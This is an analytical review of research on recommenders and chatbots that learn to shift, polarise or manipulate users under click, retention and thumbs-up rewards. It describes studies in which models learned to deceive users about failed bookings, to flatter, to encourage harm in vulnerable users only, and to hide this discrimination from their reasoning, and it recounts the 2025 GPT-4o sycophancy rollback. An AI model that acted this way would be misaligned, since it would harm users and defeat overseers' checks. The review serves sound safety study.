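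Evans and Kasirzadeh describe polarising the user as tampering with the transition function, because the user belongs to the recommender's environment. The reward function is a fixed rule under which a click earns 1 point and no click earns 0. Polarising the user changes how often clicks happen but leaves that rule alone. They therefore argue that it is a mistake to treat the user as part of the reward function, even though the user's response decides whether the recommender earns anything.

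The distinction matters because the fixes they examine for reward tampering rely on a condition called privacy, which requires that the protected hidden variable have no direct effect on the next state the system observes. The robot owner's true wishes might meet this condition, but the opinions of a recommender's users can't, because they affect what the users click on, and the record of clicks is the state. Removing clicks from the record would remove this effect, but also the information the recommender needs to plan ahead.

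Where the user belongs in the formal model depends partly on how the problem is set up. The 2024 paper by Carroll and colleagues puts the user's state inside the reward function, which is natural for a chatbot rewarded by a person's rating. But that state still affects what the person types next, so the privacy condition fails there too.

Evans and Kasirzadeh conclude that a media recommender built entirely with reinforcement learning is either unsafe or almost certainly not commercially viable. They argue that planning ahead requires a record of how users respond, and that platforms will insist on rewarding engagement, so tampering will be learnable. The diagram doesn't support a conclusion this strong, because by their definition tampering is learnable only if some change in the user would increase reward, and a path in the diagram can't show that. A designer may also be able to change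 the objective so that the recommender gets no reward for effects that come through changing the user's opinions, as *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes.

### Later simulations with other users

The polarisation effect was an assumption of the simulation. The result shows that a standard learner can discover and exploit such an effect from clicks alone, but it does not measure how large the effect is in people. Evans and Kasirzadeh based the effect on research by Bail and colleagues, which found that showing people content from the opposing side can make them more polarised, but they did not try to simulate this accurately. In the simulation, polarisation makes users click more often on articles from their own side, which is not the same as holding firmer views. The simulated users also never become less polarised or leave the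 platform, however many unwelcome articles they see.

Sparr (2022), in *Explicit User Manipulation in Reinforcement Learning Based Recommender Systems*, a master's thesis inspired by their paper, used more elaborate simulated users. Each has a political belief b between −1 (left) and 1 (right). Articles fall into seven categories from far left to far right, and each has a position c on the same scale. If d = c − b is the gap between them, seeing the article shifts the user's belief by an amount proportional to

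d(1 − d²)

An article less than 1 away from a user moves them towards it, and an article further away moves them in the opposite direction. Users become easier to influence as they click more, and they may quit after too many articles they don't like.

Sparr trained three recommenders with a neural-network form of Q-learning, rewarding one for any click, one only for clicks on far-left or far-right articles, and one only for clicks on the three most moderate categories. He tested them on 1,000 simulated users alongside a random recommender and a hand-written rule that tries different categories and then keeps recommending the one with the highest click rate.

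| Recommender | Click rate | Users who quit |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 17% | 100% |
| Hand-written rule | 61% | 20% |
| Rewarded for any click | 60% | 15% |
| Rewarded for clicks on extreme articles | 59% | 18% |
| Rewarded for clicks on moderate articles | 51% | 23% |

The recommender rewarded for any click shifted beliefs only a little and on average showed no far-left or far-right articles. Fewer users ended up with extreme views, but users gathered around two peaks, one on each side, which Sparr says could be called an increase in polarisation. The recommender rewarded for clicks on extreme articles drove users to both ends of the scale. It typically began with mild articles from the user's own side and moved to extreme ones once the user was engaged.

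The difference from the earlier result probably comes from how the simulated users behave. In Sparr's model, the chance of a click depends on how far the article is from the user's belief, and an extremist offered extreme articles clicks about as often as a moderate offered moderate ones. Polarising users therefore adds almost no reward unless the designer explicitly rewards it. In Evans and Kasirzadeh's model, polarised users click more, so rewarding clicks alone is enough to give the recommender an incentive to polarise them.

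This kind of incentive can appear with other simulated users. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) found that a long-horizon recommender earned more engagement than a myopic one (7.49 against 5.71) and shifted users' preferences more. They had chosen the setup so that the incentive would show.

However, polarisation alone is not evidence of tampering. *Influence of Recommender Systems on Users* (Lankireddy and Nair, 2024) analyses a simpler learner that treats users' preferences as fixed, although in the model they shift towards whatever it recommends. The learner can still polarise users if it concentrates on what has worked so far and explores too little. Sparr's hand-written rule, which involved no training, also pushed users into seven narrow bands of belief.

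Newer simulators could allow more realistic tests. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* (2026) compares recommenders over ten rounds using a learned model of users. The simulated responses change when the researchers alter a user's history, but the study measures engagement and does not test for tampering. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (2026) simulates users with language models, but they keep no memory of earlier posts, and the paper does not settle how well such simulations reflect people.

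Studying a real platform would avoid that problem but raise others. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (2023) points out that it is hard to show that a harmful shift in users has occurred, partly because people disagree about which shifts are harmful.

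## Session and retention rewards in working recommenders and chatbots

Evans and Kasirzadeh's simulated recommender earned a point for each click. Real platforms also want people to come back, but return visits are a poor training signal because they are infrequent, happen late, and are hard to attribute to particular items. Someone who returns on Friday may have seen hundreds of items since Monday, any of which could have prompted the return. Developers therefore often reward earlier behaviour that tends to precede a return.

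### From activity logs to rewards

*Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (Wang, Ryzner and colleagues, 2026) looks for early signs that infrequent users of Pinterest, a site for browsing and saving images, will return to it regularly. Among people who had used the site on at most one day in each of the previous two weeks, about 4% went on to use it on at least three days in each of the next two. Saving images and following a trail from one image to related ones predicted this change. Clicking a lot and glancing at many topics predicted the opposite, once the researchers allowed for how much each person had seen. Given one person who became a regular user and one who didn't, their model correctly identified the regular user only 65–70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

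From these results the team built three rewards for a recommended image:

- It earns credit for each save, download or screenshot that the user makes between seeing it and the end of the session. If rᵢ is the value of the user's i-th action after the recommendation, the reward is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …
- It loses credit if the user opens an image, leaves within a second (half a second for less regular users) and does nothing useful afterwards.
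- It counts double in training if the user engages with it and it resembles none of their established interests.

The system pairs each recommendation with what the same user did later that day, so the reward covers hours rather than weeks. For the session reward and the penalty, a ranking model learns a separate prediction for each image, and the site combines this with its forecasts of immediate actions. The system doesn't plan sequences of recommendations. But formally myopic training can still reward later effects on the user, so an image that puts someone in the mood to keep browsing gets credit for the browsing. The same applies to the chatbot that gets a single reward when a user returns within a week.

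Live tests on 1.5% of traffic, most lasting three to four weeks, showed small gains. The session reward raised the number of visits with at least one meaningful action by 0.36% and the number of weekly users by about 0.1%. The penalty raised total time in the app by 0.35%, although an earlier version with a one-second limit for everyone had lowered retention among less regular users. Wang and colleagues also found that people came back about two hours sooner after sessions of more than five minutes. They acknowledge that this is only a correlation. Keen users probably stay longer and return sooner whatever the site shows them.

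Kuaishou, a Chinese short-video and live-streaming company, has tested a reward that extends much further into the future. *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025) treats each viewer and each author (someone who posts or streams) as a pair with a shared history. The log records whether the viewer clicks, watches properly, follows the author or sends a virtual gift, and each of these counts as 1. The system's action is a weight that moves the author up or down in the viewer's ranking. A form of Q-learning estimates how many future clicks, views, follows and gifts each weight will lead to.

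Each step in this process is one interaction between the viewer and the streamer, however long the gap before the next. A discount factor of 0.9 worked best in simulation, so a gift ten interactions away still counts for about a third as much as an immediate one. For a viewer who sees a streamer once a week, that gift is ten weeks away. The logs were too short to follow most pairs for long, and engineers could link an interaction to the pair's previous one only 47% of the time. They trained another model to predict the missing next state, so the reward for building a relationship depends partly on a forecast of how it will develop.

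With simulated users, the system had a click rate of 0.50, against 0.59 for a recommender that ranked by immediate response, but its sessions lasted about 13 requests instead of 2. Kuaishou then tried it on live streams from July to October 2024, with more than 20 million users in the treatment group, ranking authors by expected follows and gifts. Revenue rose by 38.64% (95% confidence interval 13% to 60%), and the number of people sending gifts each week rose by 5.37%. If the revenue came mainly from gifts, each giver spent nearly a third more on average. On the short-video feed, where the system's objective was watch time, weekly retention rose by 0.021%. Even with a billion users, that would be 210,000 people, not the millions of extra active users that Li and colleagues equate it with.

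These systems measure user satisfaction by session length, watch time and click rate. A viewer who has found a favourite singer could score the same on all three as one who regrets the month's spending.

### Companion chatbots

Chai Research, whose app offers chatbots that act as friends, mentors or fictional characters, described its methods in unusual detail in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023). The researchers started from GPT-J, an open language model with 6 billion parameters, which they had tuned on novels. They needed no paid raters because they took the labels from the app's logs. Depending on the version, a reply counted as good if the user then sent another message or two, if the user didn't press the button for a different reply, or if the user gave it enough stars.

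A smaller language model, the reward model, learned to predict the label from the recent conversation and the reply. Whenever a user sent a message, the chatbot, whose weights never changed, drafted four replies, and the app sent the one with the highest predicted score.

The team tested versions on live users, first by the length of conversations over at least twelve hours. They then compared the more promising ones by how many new users were active on the thirtieth day, with at least 10,000 people in each group. The paper's summary reports conversations up to 70% longer and retention up by more than 30%. The two figures don't describe the same result. In the thirty-day comparison, conversations grew much less, as these changes relative to a chatbot with no reward model show:

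| The reward model predicts that the user will | Conversation length | Users active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Continue the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| Not ask for a different reply | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Do both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

Of the two single labels, the one that selected replies users were content to keep lengthened conversations less, and only slightly, but doubled the gain in retention. That looks more like better service than a trick to hold people, though it isn't proof, since people may also be content to keep a flattering reply. Both labels covered only the next message or two, so no reply got credit for a visit the following week. The developers used retention only to compare versions.

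Published accounts from 2025 and 2026 are patchy. The closest to training for retention is *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026), which reports a three-week test of a deployed chat system with about 6,700 users in each group. The share of users returning rose by 2.15 percentage points on day 1 and 2.60 on day 7, while time spent in conversation did not change. The closest match at Chai is the label that records when a user does not ask for a different reply, which raised retention far more than it raised conversation length. In the 2026 paper's tests with simulated users, four of 22 user behaviours changed clearly, with more appreciation, agreement and positive feeling, and less disagreement. Either better replies or more ingratiating ones could explain these changes.

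*CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes commercial character chatbots. Their developers judge each new version mainly by how often users engage at all and how much engaged users use it, and also track faults such as needless refusals. Comparing versions on these measures is different from crediting a single reply with a later visit. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) covers a much shorter horizon, with developers training a model on the "Love" reactions that users leave on single messages. The most aggressive version got 28% more "Love" reactions, with the largest gains in role-play, relationship support and companionship, and its tone became noticeably more "positive and bubbly".

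Outsiders can study how an app behaves, but they can infer little from that about how its developers trained it. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2025) examines how six apps, including Replika, Character.ai and Chai, respond when a user says goodbye, and notes that their revenue depends on engagement. A chatbot that begs someone to stay might have learned to do so from a reward for long sessions, or from novels in its training data. For most of these apps, there appears to be no public account of whether the developers train on session length or return visits.

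### Practising on simulated users

Assistants that book trips or handle customer requests usually train for a different reward, which is finishing the task. This takes several turns, and a half-trained model would try the patience of real customers, so developers use a user simulator. Qian, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *UserRL*, built eight such environments, five of which they used for training. One round goes as follows:

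1. The assistant gets a task, such as booking a trip for someone whose preferences it does not know. Another language model plays that person.
2. The two hold eight separate conversations about the same task, each of up to 16 turns.
3. After each turn, the environment awards points if the assistant has made progress.
4. The training program turns each conversation's points into a single score. In the version that worked best, a point at turn j counts for γ^(j−1), so earlier progress is worth more.
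5. The program subtracts the average score of the eight conversations and divides by their standard deviation. Every turn the assistant took in a conversation gets the result as its credit, and the update makes replies with positive credit more likely.

A small example uses four conversations instead of eight, with γ at 0.9. In one, the assistant asks about dates at turn 1 and finds the right hotel at turn 2, which scores 0.9. In another, it finds the hotel at turn 4 and scores 0.73. The other two fail and score 0. The average and the standard deviation are both about 0.41, so the credits are roughly +1.2, +0.8, −1 and −1. The question about dates earned no points itself, but it gets +1.2 because the assistant found the right hotel on the next turn.

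The myopic alternative is to give each turn only its own points. Qian and colleagues found that training then quickly collapsed because so many turns earned nothing. Developers therefore have a practical reason to prefer longer horizons, unrelated to keeping users hooked. But if the points came from return visits, the same calculation would give credit for those visits to a remark that unsettled the user on the first turn.

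Most points in UserRL come from task success, such as choosing the right travel option or guessing what the user has in mind. In one environment, though, the assistant argues against the simulated user's opinion and earns points when the user's attitude shifts. The smaller of the two models scored 0.40 in this environment before training and between 0.45 and 0.58 afterwards, depending on how the program assigned credit. The same method therefore taught a model to change a simulated user's state when rewarded for it, although this is not reward hacking because the designers had asked for persuasion.

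The results also depend on who plays the user. Developers often use an ordinary assistant model, which is unusually cooperative. In *MIMESIS*, Phan, Huynh and colleagues (2026) found that one fixed assistant succeeded in 63.6% of its tasks with real users but in 82–84% when leading commercial models simulated them. They therefore trained their own simulator on human conversations, including some in which people had explained why they sent a message and what they thought of the reply. They also trained it to show 13 awkward habits, such as changing the requirements midway or refusing to clarify.

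The team then froze the simulator and trained an assistant against it, with rewards for task success. When nine unfamiliar simulators played the user, this assistant scored 29.5 on average, against 26.1 for one trained with an off-the-shelf simulator. Another version scored 31.1. During its training, a coaching model read the simulated user's private thoughts after each reply and wrote a note on how the reply could have been better. This training therefore used the simulated user's state directly, but as advice rather than as a reward for producing pleased thoughts.

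A frozen user simulator can still imitate someone who changes their mind, since each message depends on the conversation so far. But it can show only the kinds of change it has learned to imitate. Separate conversations contain little information about how a person's habits drift over months, so a simulator trained on them will probably never imitate a user who becomes dependent on the assistant, and training against it won't reward making users dependent. A simulator can also be too easy to persuade, in which case training rewards persuasion that would fail on real people.

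Sometimes the problem lies in the model that estimates the user's preferences. In *Enhancing Personalized Multi-Turn Dialogue with Curiosity Reward*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2025) trained a tutor on simulated students who preferred either stories or hands-on activities. After each turn, a separate model estimated the probability of each preference, and the tutor received a bonus for helping to identify the right one. One version of the bonus rewarded certainty, whether or not the estimate was correct. It was 0 when the estimate was 50–50 and about 0.69 when the estimate was certain. The tutor learned to insist on hands-on teaching even when a student had asked for stories, which made the estimate confident but meant that half the students were taught badly.

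Wan and colleagues call this "controlling behavior", in which the tutor steered the estimating model toward classifying a student as one type instead of adapting to the student's real preference. They resolved it by adding an accuracy bonus equal to the probability the model assigned to the student's true preference minus one half, so a confident mistake reduced the reward by 0.5. Because the tutor received this bonus at every turn, it prolonged conversations, and the researchers had to reward improvement since the previous turn instead. The tutor changed only the estimate, and the student's preference stayed the same throughout. The remedy also requires a record of the true preference, which is available in a simulation but usually missing from logs of real conversations.

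### When better replies get worse outcomes

Even with a realistic simulator, a developer has to choose which outcome to reward. In *TRACER*, Chen, Pan and colleagues (2026) trained a simulator on 8,040 real customer-service sessions, then had seven assistant models try to persuade simulated customers to leave their contact details in 734 cases. They counted this as a successful "conversion", even without a sale. Another language model graded the replies for accuracy, helpfulness, informativeness and empathy.

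The rankings of the assistants by reply quality and by conversion rate agreed only moderately, with a rank correlation of 0.57. Claude 4.5 Sonnet had the best-graded replies but converted fewer customers than DeepSeek-V3.2 and Qwen3-235B. When people played the customers in 100 cases, their conversion rates ranked the assistants in almost the same order as the simulator's, so the result is less likely to be an artefact of the simulator. But with only seven models, the data are compatible with no link between quality and conversion (p = 0.18) or with a much closer one.

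Still, a developer who trained on conversions would reinforce whatever earned DeepSeek its extra customers, which could be a well-timed request for a phone number or could be pressure. Chen and colleagues did not train the assistants on conversions, so their comparison can't show which of the two such training would reinforce.

### Learned tastes and changed ones

Suppose a man's video feed shows him two pottery videos a day in January, and he skips both. By March it shows him twenty a day, and he watches fifteen. He may always have been someone who would enjoy good pottery videos, which the system took two months to find, or two months of pottery videos may have given him a taste for them. The log is the same in both cases, because it does not record how he would have responded in January to the March feed. Pinterest's extra weight for new interests has the same ambiguity, since a recommendation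 counts double whether it uncovers an interest or creates one.

*Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) analyses a randomised experiment on a large Chinese short-video platform, where 28 celebrities had recorded clips telling viewers that it was late and time to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform slightly boosted these clips in the rankings between 1 and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of users. The boost ended for each user once one clip had appeared in their feed. The paper compares 100,000 users from this group with 100,000 from the rest. About 18% of the first group received a clip, compared with 2% of the second.

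The campaign backfired. That week, late-night use was 14.75% higher in the treated group, and total use was 2.18% higher. Total use stayed about 1% higher for six more weeks, and late-night use was still 3.6% higher in the eighth week after the campaign. Among people who never opened the app at night, use did not differ between the two groups, which supports the idea that the boost caused the increase. The platform ranked videos by predicted responses such as viewing time, likes and shares, so use could rise for weeks without the system being rewarded for long-term use.

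Luo and colleagues argue that the recommender had discovered tastes that people already had. Before the campaign, it showed some users few celebrity videos, so it had little evidence of whether they would watch more until the clips provided it. A passing novelty is unlikely to explain the results, because the feeds of treated users shifted towards related entertainment over the next eight weeks. The share of gaming videos rose by 3.9% and anime by 2.5%, while the shares of books and current affairs fell.

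They also considered a rival explanation, that the clips worked as advertising and made people want more of this content. To examine it, they split viewing into two factors:

videos watched = videos recommended × share of recommended videos that people watch

If the system has learned, the mix of recommended videos should change, and if people's tastes have changed, they should watch a different share of what they get. The mix did shift, and treated users watched a larger share of the recommendations in almost every category. Better choices within each category would increase that share, but so would a greater appetite for short videos, so the split alone can't show whether tastes changed.

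A platform could separate the two more directly by showing such clips to two random groups and letting the recommender learn from only one group's responses. If use stayed high in both groups, the clips would have changed the people. If it stayed high only in the group the recommender had learned from, the new recommendations would be the cause. Even then, learning and change can follow one another, since a system that learns that someone mildly likes celebrity gossip and shows it to them for eight weeks may strengthen that liking.

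## What single-turn feedback training avoids and what it still rewards

Single-turn feedback training doesn't reward a chatbot for making someone dependent on it by next month, but still rewards anything that raises the rating of the current reply. It also doesn't penalise a reply for later harm, so it sometimes favours bad behaviour that training over a longer horizon would have discouraged.

### Three effects of the horizon

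Researchers have given conflicting advice about horizons. Krueger and colleagues argued for keeping systems myopic. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt gave examples in which even a single step creates an incentive to influence people. A 2019 talk about YouTube's recommender suggested that a longer horizon can remove such an incentive. Carroll and colleagues reconcile these views by separating three effects.

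A system trained with a short horizon can't learn influence that takes many steps. Suppose it takes ten conversations to convince a man that his friends are bad for him. Training on single replies doesn't include the result of the tenth conversation, so it can't reinforce the steps that lead there. A deployed chatbot might still happen to convince him over ten conversations, but training won't have favoured that outcome.

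A short horizon also removes the incentive for some influence the system could carry out, because that influence would lose more reward than it gains within the horizon. For example, converting Bob to conspiracy theories increases total reward only if the horizon is at least three steps. By Theorem 1, a permanent change that raises long-run reward also increases total reward over a long enough horizon.

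A short horizon can also leave in place an incentive to influence users that a longer one could remove. Some kinds of influence raise reward now but reduce it later, and a short horizon doesn't count the later loss.

The effects can combine awkwardly. In an appendix example by Carroll and colleagues, leaving the user alone earns 1 point per step. Influencing the user loses 10 points at each of the first two steps, then earns 9, 8, 7 and so on as the benefits shrink.

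| Steps that count | Total from influencing | Total from leaving alone |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | −20 | 2 |
| 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 6 | 10 | 6 |
| 15 | 19 | 15 |
| 16 | 15 | 16 |

The influence increases total reward only if the horizon is between 6 and 15 steps. Lengthening the horizon from 4 steps to 10 would therefore create the incentive, but lengthening it further to 20 would remove it. To predict which would happen, a developer would need to know how this particular influence affects reward over time.

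### Clickbait, where the longer horizon does better

Carroll and colleagues use clickbait to show how a longer horizon can help. A recommender can show a reader news or clickbait. Clickbait gets more engagement at first, but it disappoints the reader, who then trusts the recommendations less. These invented scores have the same pattern:

| Reader's state | Score for news | Score for clickbait |
|---|---|---|
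| Trusting | 5 | 8 |
| Disillusioned | 1 | 0 |

If clickbait always leaves the reader disillusioned and one news item restores their trust, a myopic recommender alternates between the two. It shows a trusting reader clickbait because clickbait scores 8 points and news scores 5. Once the reader is disillusioned, news scores slightly better, so the recommender shows news until trust returns at the next step, then shows clickbait again. Over ten steps it earns 45 points, while showing news throughout would earn 50.

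With a horizon of two steps, the best plan is news followed by clickbait, which earns 13, compared with 10 for news twice and 9 for clickbait followed by news. It wins because the recommender's calculation ends before the reader's disappointment lowers its reward. If the visit ends after those two steps, the reader gets clickbait as the last item. If the recommender replans two steps ahead at every step, it always chooses news, because it never reaches the last step of its plan. A session reward also favors ending on clickbait, because it doesn't cover any disappointment that sets in after the session.

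Carroll and colleagues write that YouTube tried longer horizons partly to avoid clickbait, and that this worked. They warn that longer horizons could also reward a recommender for fostering addiction, which takes longer to bring about and keeps producing reward for longer. They present this as a hypothetical and leave open whether real recommenders discover such strategies.

A developer can lengthen the horizon without intending to. In 2016, YouTube ranked videos by how long it expected the user to keep watching in that session. The procedure looks myopic, since it just picks the best video for now, but Carroll and colleagues show what can happen when a company repeats it:

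1. A model predicts, for each candidate video, the total watch time in the rest of the session.
2. The site shows the video with the highest prediction.
3. The company retrains the model on the resulting sessions and returns to the first step.

The second round's predictions describe sessions in which the first round's policy chose the later videos, and each later round builds on the previous one in the same way. This process is called policy iteration, and it is a standard way to solve a long-horizon problem. If the predictions are accurate enough, it ends at the same policy as reinforcement learning on the whole session. Real predictions contain errors, users change for other reasons, and sites filter and reorder their lists, so actual systems may stop well short of that policy.

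### The rating comes after the reply

Training a language model on single replies can still reward it for changing users, even though each conversation turn is a single step. The rater reads the reply before rating it, so a reply can affect its own rating by flattering them, alarming them or convincing them of something false.

Bob's example shows how much it matters whether ratings come before or after exposure. He would score conspiracy theories at −100 before seeing them but at +100 after they convert him, while doing nothing scores 10. If he gives ratings afterwards, converting him is therefore the best policy even with a horizon of one step. No real reply converts anyone so completely, but when two replies are close in quality, a smaller shift can be enough to change which one scores higher.

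Carroll and colleagues describe the usual training of language models on human ratings in two ways, both correct. If a step is a whole reply, the training is myopic. If a step is one token (a word or piece of a word), the rating comes after several hundred steps, each of which may have influenced the rater a little. The training therefore gives a reply full credit for what it leads the user to think by the time they finish reading it, but none for what they think next week.

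The tricks a model can learn also depend on who rates its replies. A model usually has no information about the paid annotator who will compare its replies, so it can learn only tricks that work on annotators in general. But users reveal a lot about themselves in conversation, so a model trained on their ratings can learn which tricks work on which people.

### Simulated users who press thumbs up

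Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) tested this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model that Meta had already trained for safety. Other language models played the users and gave feedback. Each round of training collected new conversations and labelled the best-received ones thumbs up and the worst-received thumbs down. It then made the model more likely to give replies like those in the first group and less likely to give replies like those in the second. The next round started with the updated model.

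The researchers built four settings, with conversations of one or two turns:

| Setting | Turns | What earns good feedback | What the model learned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Therapy talk | 1 | Support for a harmful desire, such as drug use | To encourage it |
| Political questions | 1 | Agreement with the user's politics | To agree strongly, even with extreme views |
| Booking assistance | 2 | No mention of a booking error the user can't see | To claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
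| Advice on an action | 2 | A good experience after doing something harmful | To leave out the risks, so that more users do it |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, although the model had rarely shown it at the start except in some of the advice cases. It also appeared in Gemma-2 models with up to 27 billion parameters.

Some of these settings don't involve changing the user. In therapy talk and political questions, the simulated users already want approval, and the model learns to supply it. In booking assistance, the model gets a thumbs up by giving the user a false belief. The advice setting comes closest to the argument about user states, because the first reply changes what the user does, which changes how they feel when they rate the rest of the conversation. It is also the least realistic setting, and Williams and colleagues concede that having every user enjoy the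 harmful action is artificial.

In a more realistic version of the therapy setting, most users rewarded sensible advice. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in that 2% and treated everyone else well. The descriptions of vulnerable users included hints that they were gullible or overdependent on the chatbot, but the result held without these hints.

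The rarity of vulnerable users offers little protection, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose sensible advice earns a reward of 0.8 from ordinary users and 0.4 from vulnerable ones, while encouragement earns 0.1 from ordinary users and 0.9 from vulnerable ones.

| Policy | Average reward with 2% vulnerable |
|---|---|
| Sensible advice for everyone | 0.792 |
| Encouragement for everyone | 0.116 |
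| Encouragement only for vulnerable users | 0.802 |

Encouraging everyone would greatly lower the model's score. But if the model can tell the two groups apart, it can encourage only the vulnerable 2% without lowering its score with the other 98%, so the targeted policy is best however small the vulnerable group is. A smaller group only gives training fewer chances to find that policy. A developer who tracked average satisfaction would see it rise by 0.01 and might reasonably attribute that to better service.

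Adding conversations from safety datasets to each round of training did little to reduce the harmful behaviour in therapy chats, even when they made up as much as 75% of the training data. It did improve the model's scores on standard tests, which could falsely reassure a developer. Even without the added data, those tests were poor at detecting the harmful behaviour. Models trained on vulnerable users often scored no worse for sycophancy or toxicity than the original model, and when 2% of users were vulnerable, there was no difference in scores.

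The other remedy used GPT-4o-mini as a judge to remove harmful conversations before training. This often reduced the harm, but no version of the judge worked best everywhere. In booking assistance, it stopped the model from lying about successful bookings, but the model learned instead to ask whether the user really wanted to travel in such weather, which the judge was worse at recognising. In therapy talk and political questions, the judge recognised most harmful replies, but the model still learned harmful behaviour from the borderline ones it failed to remove.

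Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten steps, but training became unstable and harm did not increase significantly compared with horizons of one or two steps. The experiments therefore show what models can learn from short-horizon feedback, but not how much worse a longer horizon would be. They also involved no real users, so Williams and colleagues point to a study by Wen and colleagues from the same year, in which training on human ratings led models to mislead the raters about whether answers and code were correct.

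### Newer and larger models

Two 2026 studies repeat parts of this work on other models. In *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters in three of the settings, using equal numbers of vulnerable and ordinary simulated users. They measured how much more harmfully each model treated the vulnerable users.

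Larger models exploited vulnerable users less in therapy talk (the rank correlation with size was −0.84), but more in the advice and political settings (+0.81 and +0.72). The therapy prompts cast the model as a therapist and describe the user's vulnerability openly. In the other two settings, a general-purpose chatbot has to infer the vulnerability from how the user writes, and larger models are probably better at that. One trained model encouraged an aspiring fashion model who was thinking of smoking to stay thin ("Go for it!"), but suggested healthier ways to relax when the user was a cautious new parent.

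Eshuijs and colleagues also found that the training method matters, which complicates the view of Williams and colleagues that the problem stems from imperfect feedback and not the method. The 2024 experiments by Williams and colleagues drew 160 conversations per round and trained on the ten best and ten worst, so a single unusual and harmful reply could shape the model if it scored well. The 2026 method compares five replies to the same prompt, so it mostly reinforces replies the model already produces fairly often, and rare harmful replies get little reinforcement. In therapy conversations, some safe replies also scored about as well as harmful ones, and the larger models tended to learn the safe ones.

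Most of these models date from 2024 or earlier, but Biddulph and Carroll (2026) studied a more recent one, Qwen3-30B-A3B, in *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible*. Their simulated users ask whether a delusional idea is true, such as that new streetlights are watching them. Summaries of past conversations show whether each user trusts AI or is sceptical of it. The reward favours reasonable answers to sceptics and agreement with trusting users. Every version of the model they examined during reinforcement learning agreed with trusting users' delusions in at least 20% of cases, and its written reasoning rarely explained why it treated the two groups differently.

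The study shows that a newer model can learn to discriminate in this way without putting it into words. It doesn't show that real feedback would favour agreement, because the researchers designed this reward to do so. Biddulph and Carroll then kept the model's weights fixed and had another language model repeatedly rewrite the first model's instructions to raise the reward. The resulting instructions described the strategy openly, and deleting those passages reduced the behaviour.

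### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case with real users is the ChatGPT update that OpenAI withdrew in spring 2025. OpenAI says the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, along with fresher data and changes to memory. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

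A new signal can do this without anyone touching the old one. Suppose the main signal scores an honest reply at 0.8 and a flattering one at 0.6, while users' thumbs score them at 0.6 and 0.9. If the thumbs have a weight of w and the main signal has the rest, flattery wins when

0.3w > 0.2(1 − w)

which is to say when w is above 0.4. Below that, the thumbs make training slightly less averse to flattery. Just above it, the preferred reply switches. The numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published its own, but they show how a set of small changes could push a model past a threshold that none of them would have crossed alone.

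The company began the release on Thursday 24 April and finished it the next day. By Sunday it could see that the model was validating doubts, fuelling anger and urging impulsive actions. It changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

OpenAI's pre-release checks missed the model's sycophancy, and none of them measured it specifically. Some expert testers thought the model felt "slightly off", but OpenAI gave more weight to small user trials, which looked good. Those trials relied on thumbs ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, so they shared a weakness with the new training signal. If people press thumbs up for flattery, flattery will score well in both.

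It is less clear how much the thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback contributed to the sycophancy, because OpenAI published no comparison of the update with and without it. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026) traces sycophancy through every stage of several fully open training pipelines. It finds that most of it arises before the model learns from people's preferences, while it is learning to predict text and then to imitate example answers.

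*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) offers a way to reconcile the two. It proves that preference training increases sycophancy when sycophantic replies are overrepresented among the model's highest-scoring ones. Suppose 30 of 100 draft replies agree with a user's mistake. Training will make agreement more common if six of the ten highest-scoring drafts agree, and less common if only one does. The sycophancy comes from earlier stages of training, and feedback determines whether it increases. On this account, a signal that favours agreeable replies could have had the effect in April 2025 that OpenAI suspects, even if it did not create the tendency.

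### What a longer view would fix

OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company's first post about the rollback, attributes the sycophancy to too much focus on short-term feedback. It promises to change how the company collects and uses feedback so as to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". *Position* (2026), a paper calling for language models optimised for well-being, similarly argues that judging replies one at a time reinforces whatever seems supportive in the moment, often agreement, at the expense of the user's longer-term interests.

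If long-term satisfaction becomes part of the reward, this remedy lengthens the horizon, so all three effects of horizon apply to it. It helps when the user discovers the harm within the new window and blames the system for it. A traveller who arrives at the airport with no booking will revise a thumbs up. A man whose chatbot praised a poor business plan might do the same if he loses money within the window and connects the loss with the praise. If he blames the market instead, the longer window won't change his rating.

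But a longer window also gives the system time to change the person who will rate it. If the chatbot convinces the woman with the tax form that she can't manage alone, she may sincerely report after six months that she couldn't do without it, and her satisfaction will be high partly because of that harm.

According to the second-hand account of GPT-4o's release, return visits, a longer-term measure than a thumbs up, also favoured the sycophantic version. *Position* lists retention goals among the pressures that reinforce short-term agreement. Whether OpenAI's remedy helps therefore depends on how the company measures satisfaction. Asking people months later whether specific advice worked out would reveal some harms that thumbs ratings don't capture. Asking how happy they are with the product would reward dependence as readily as good service.

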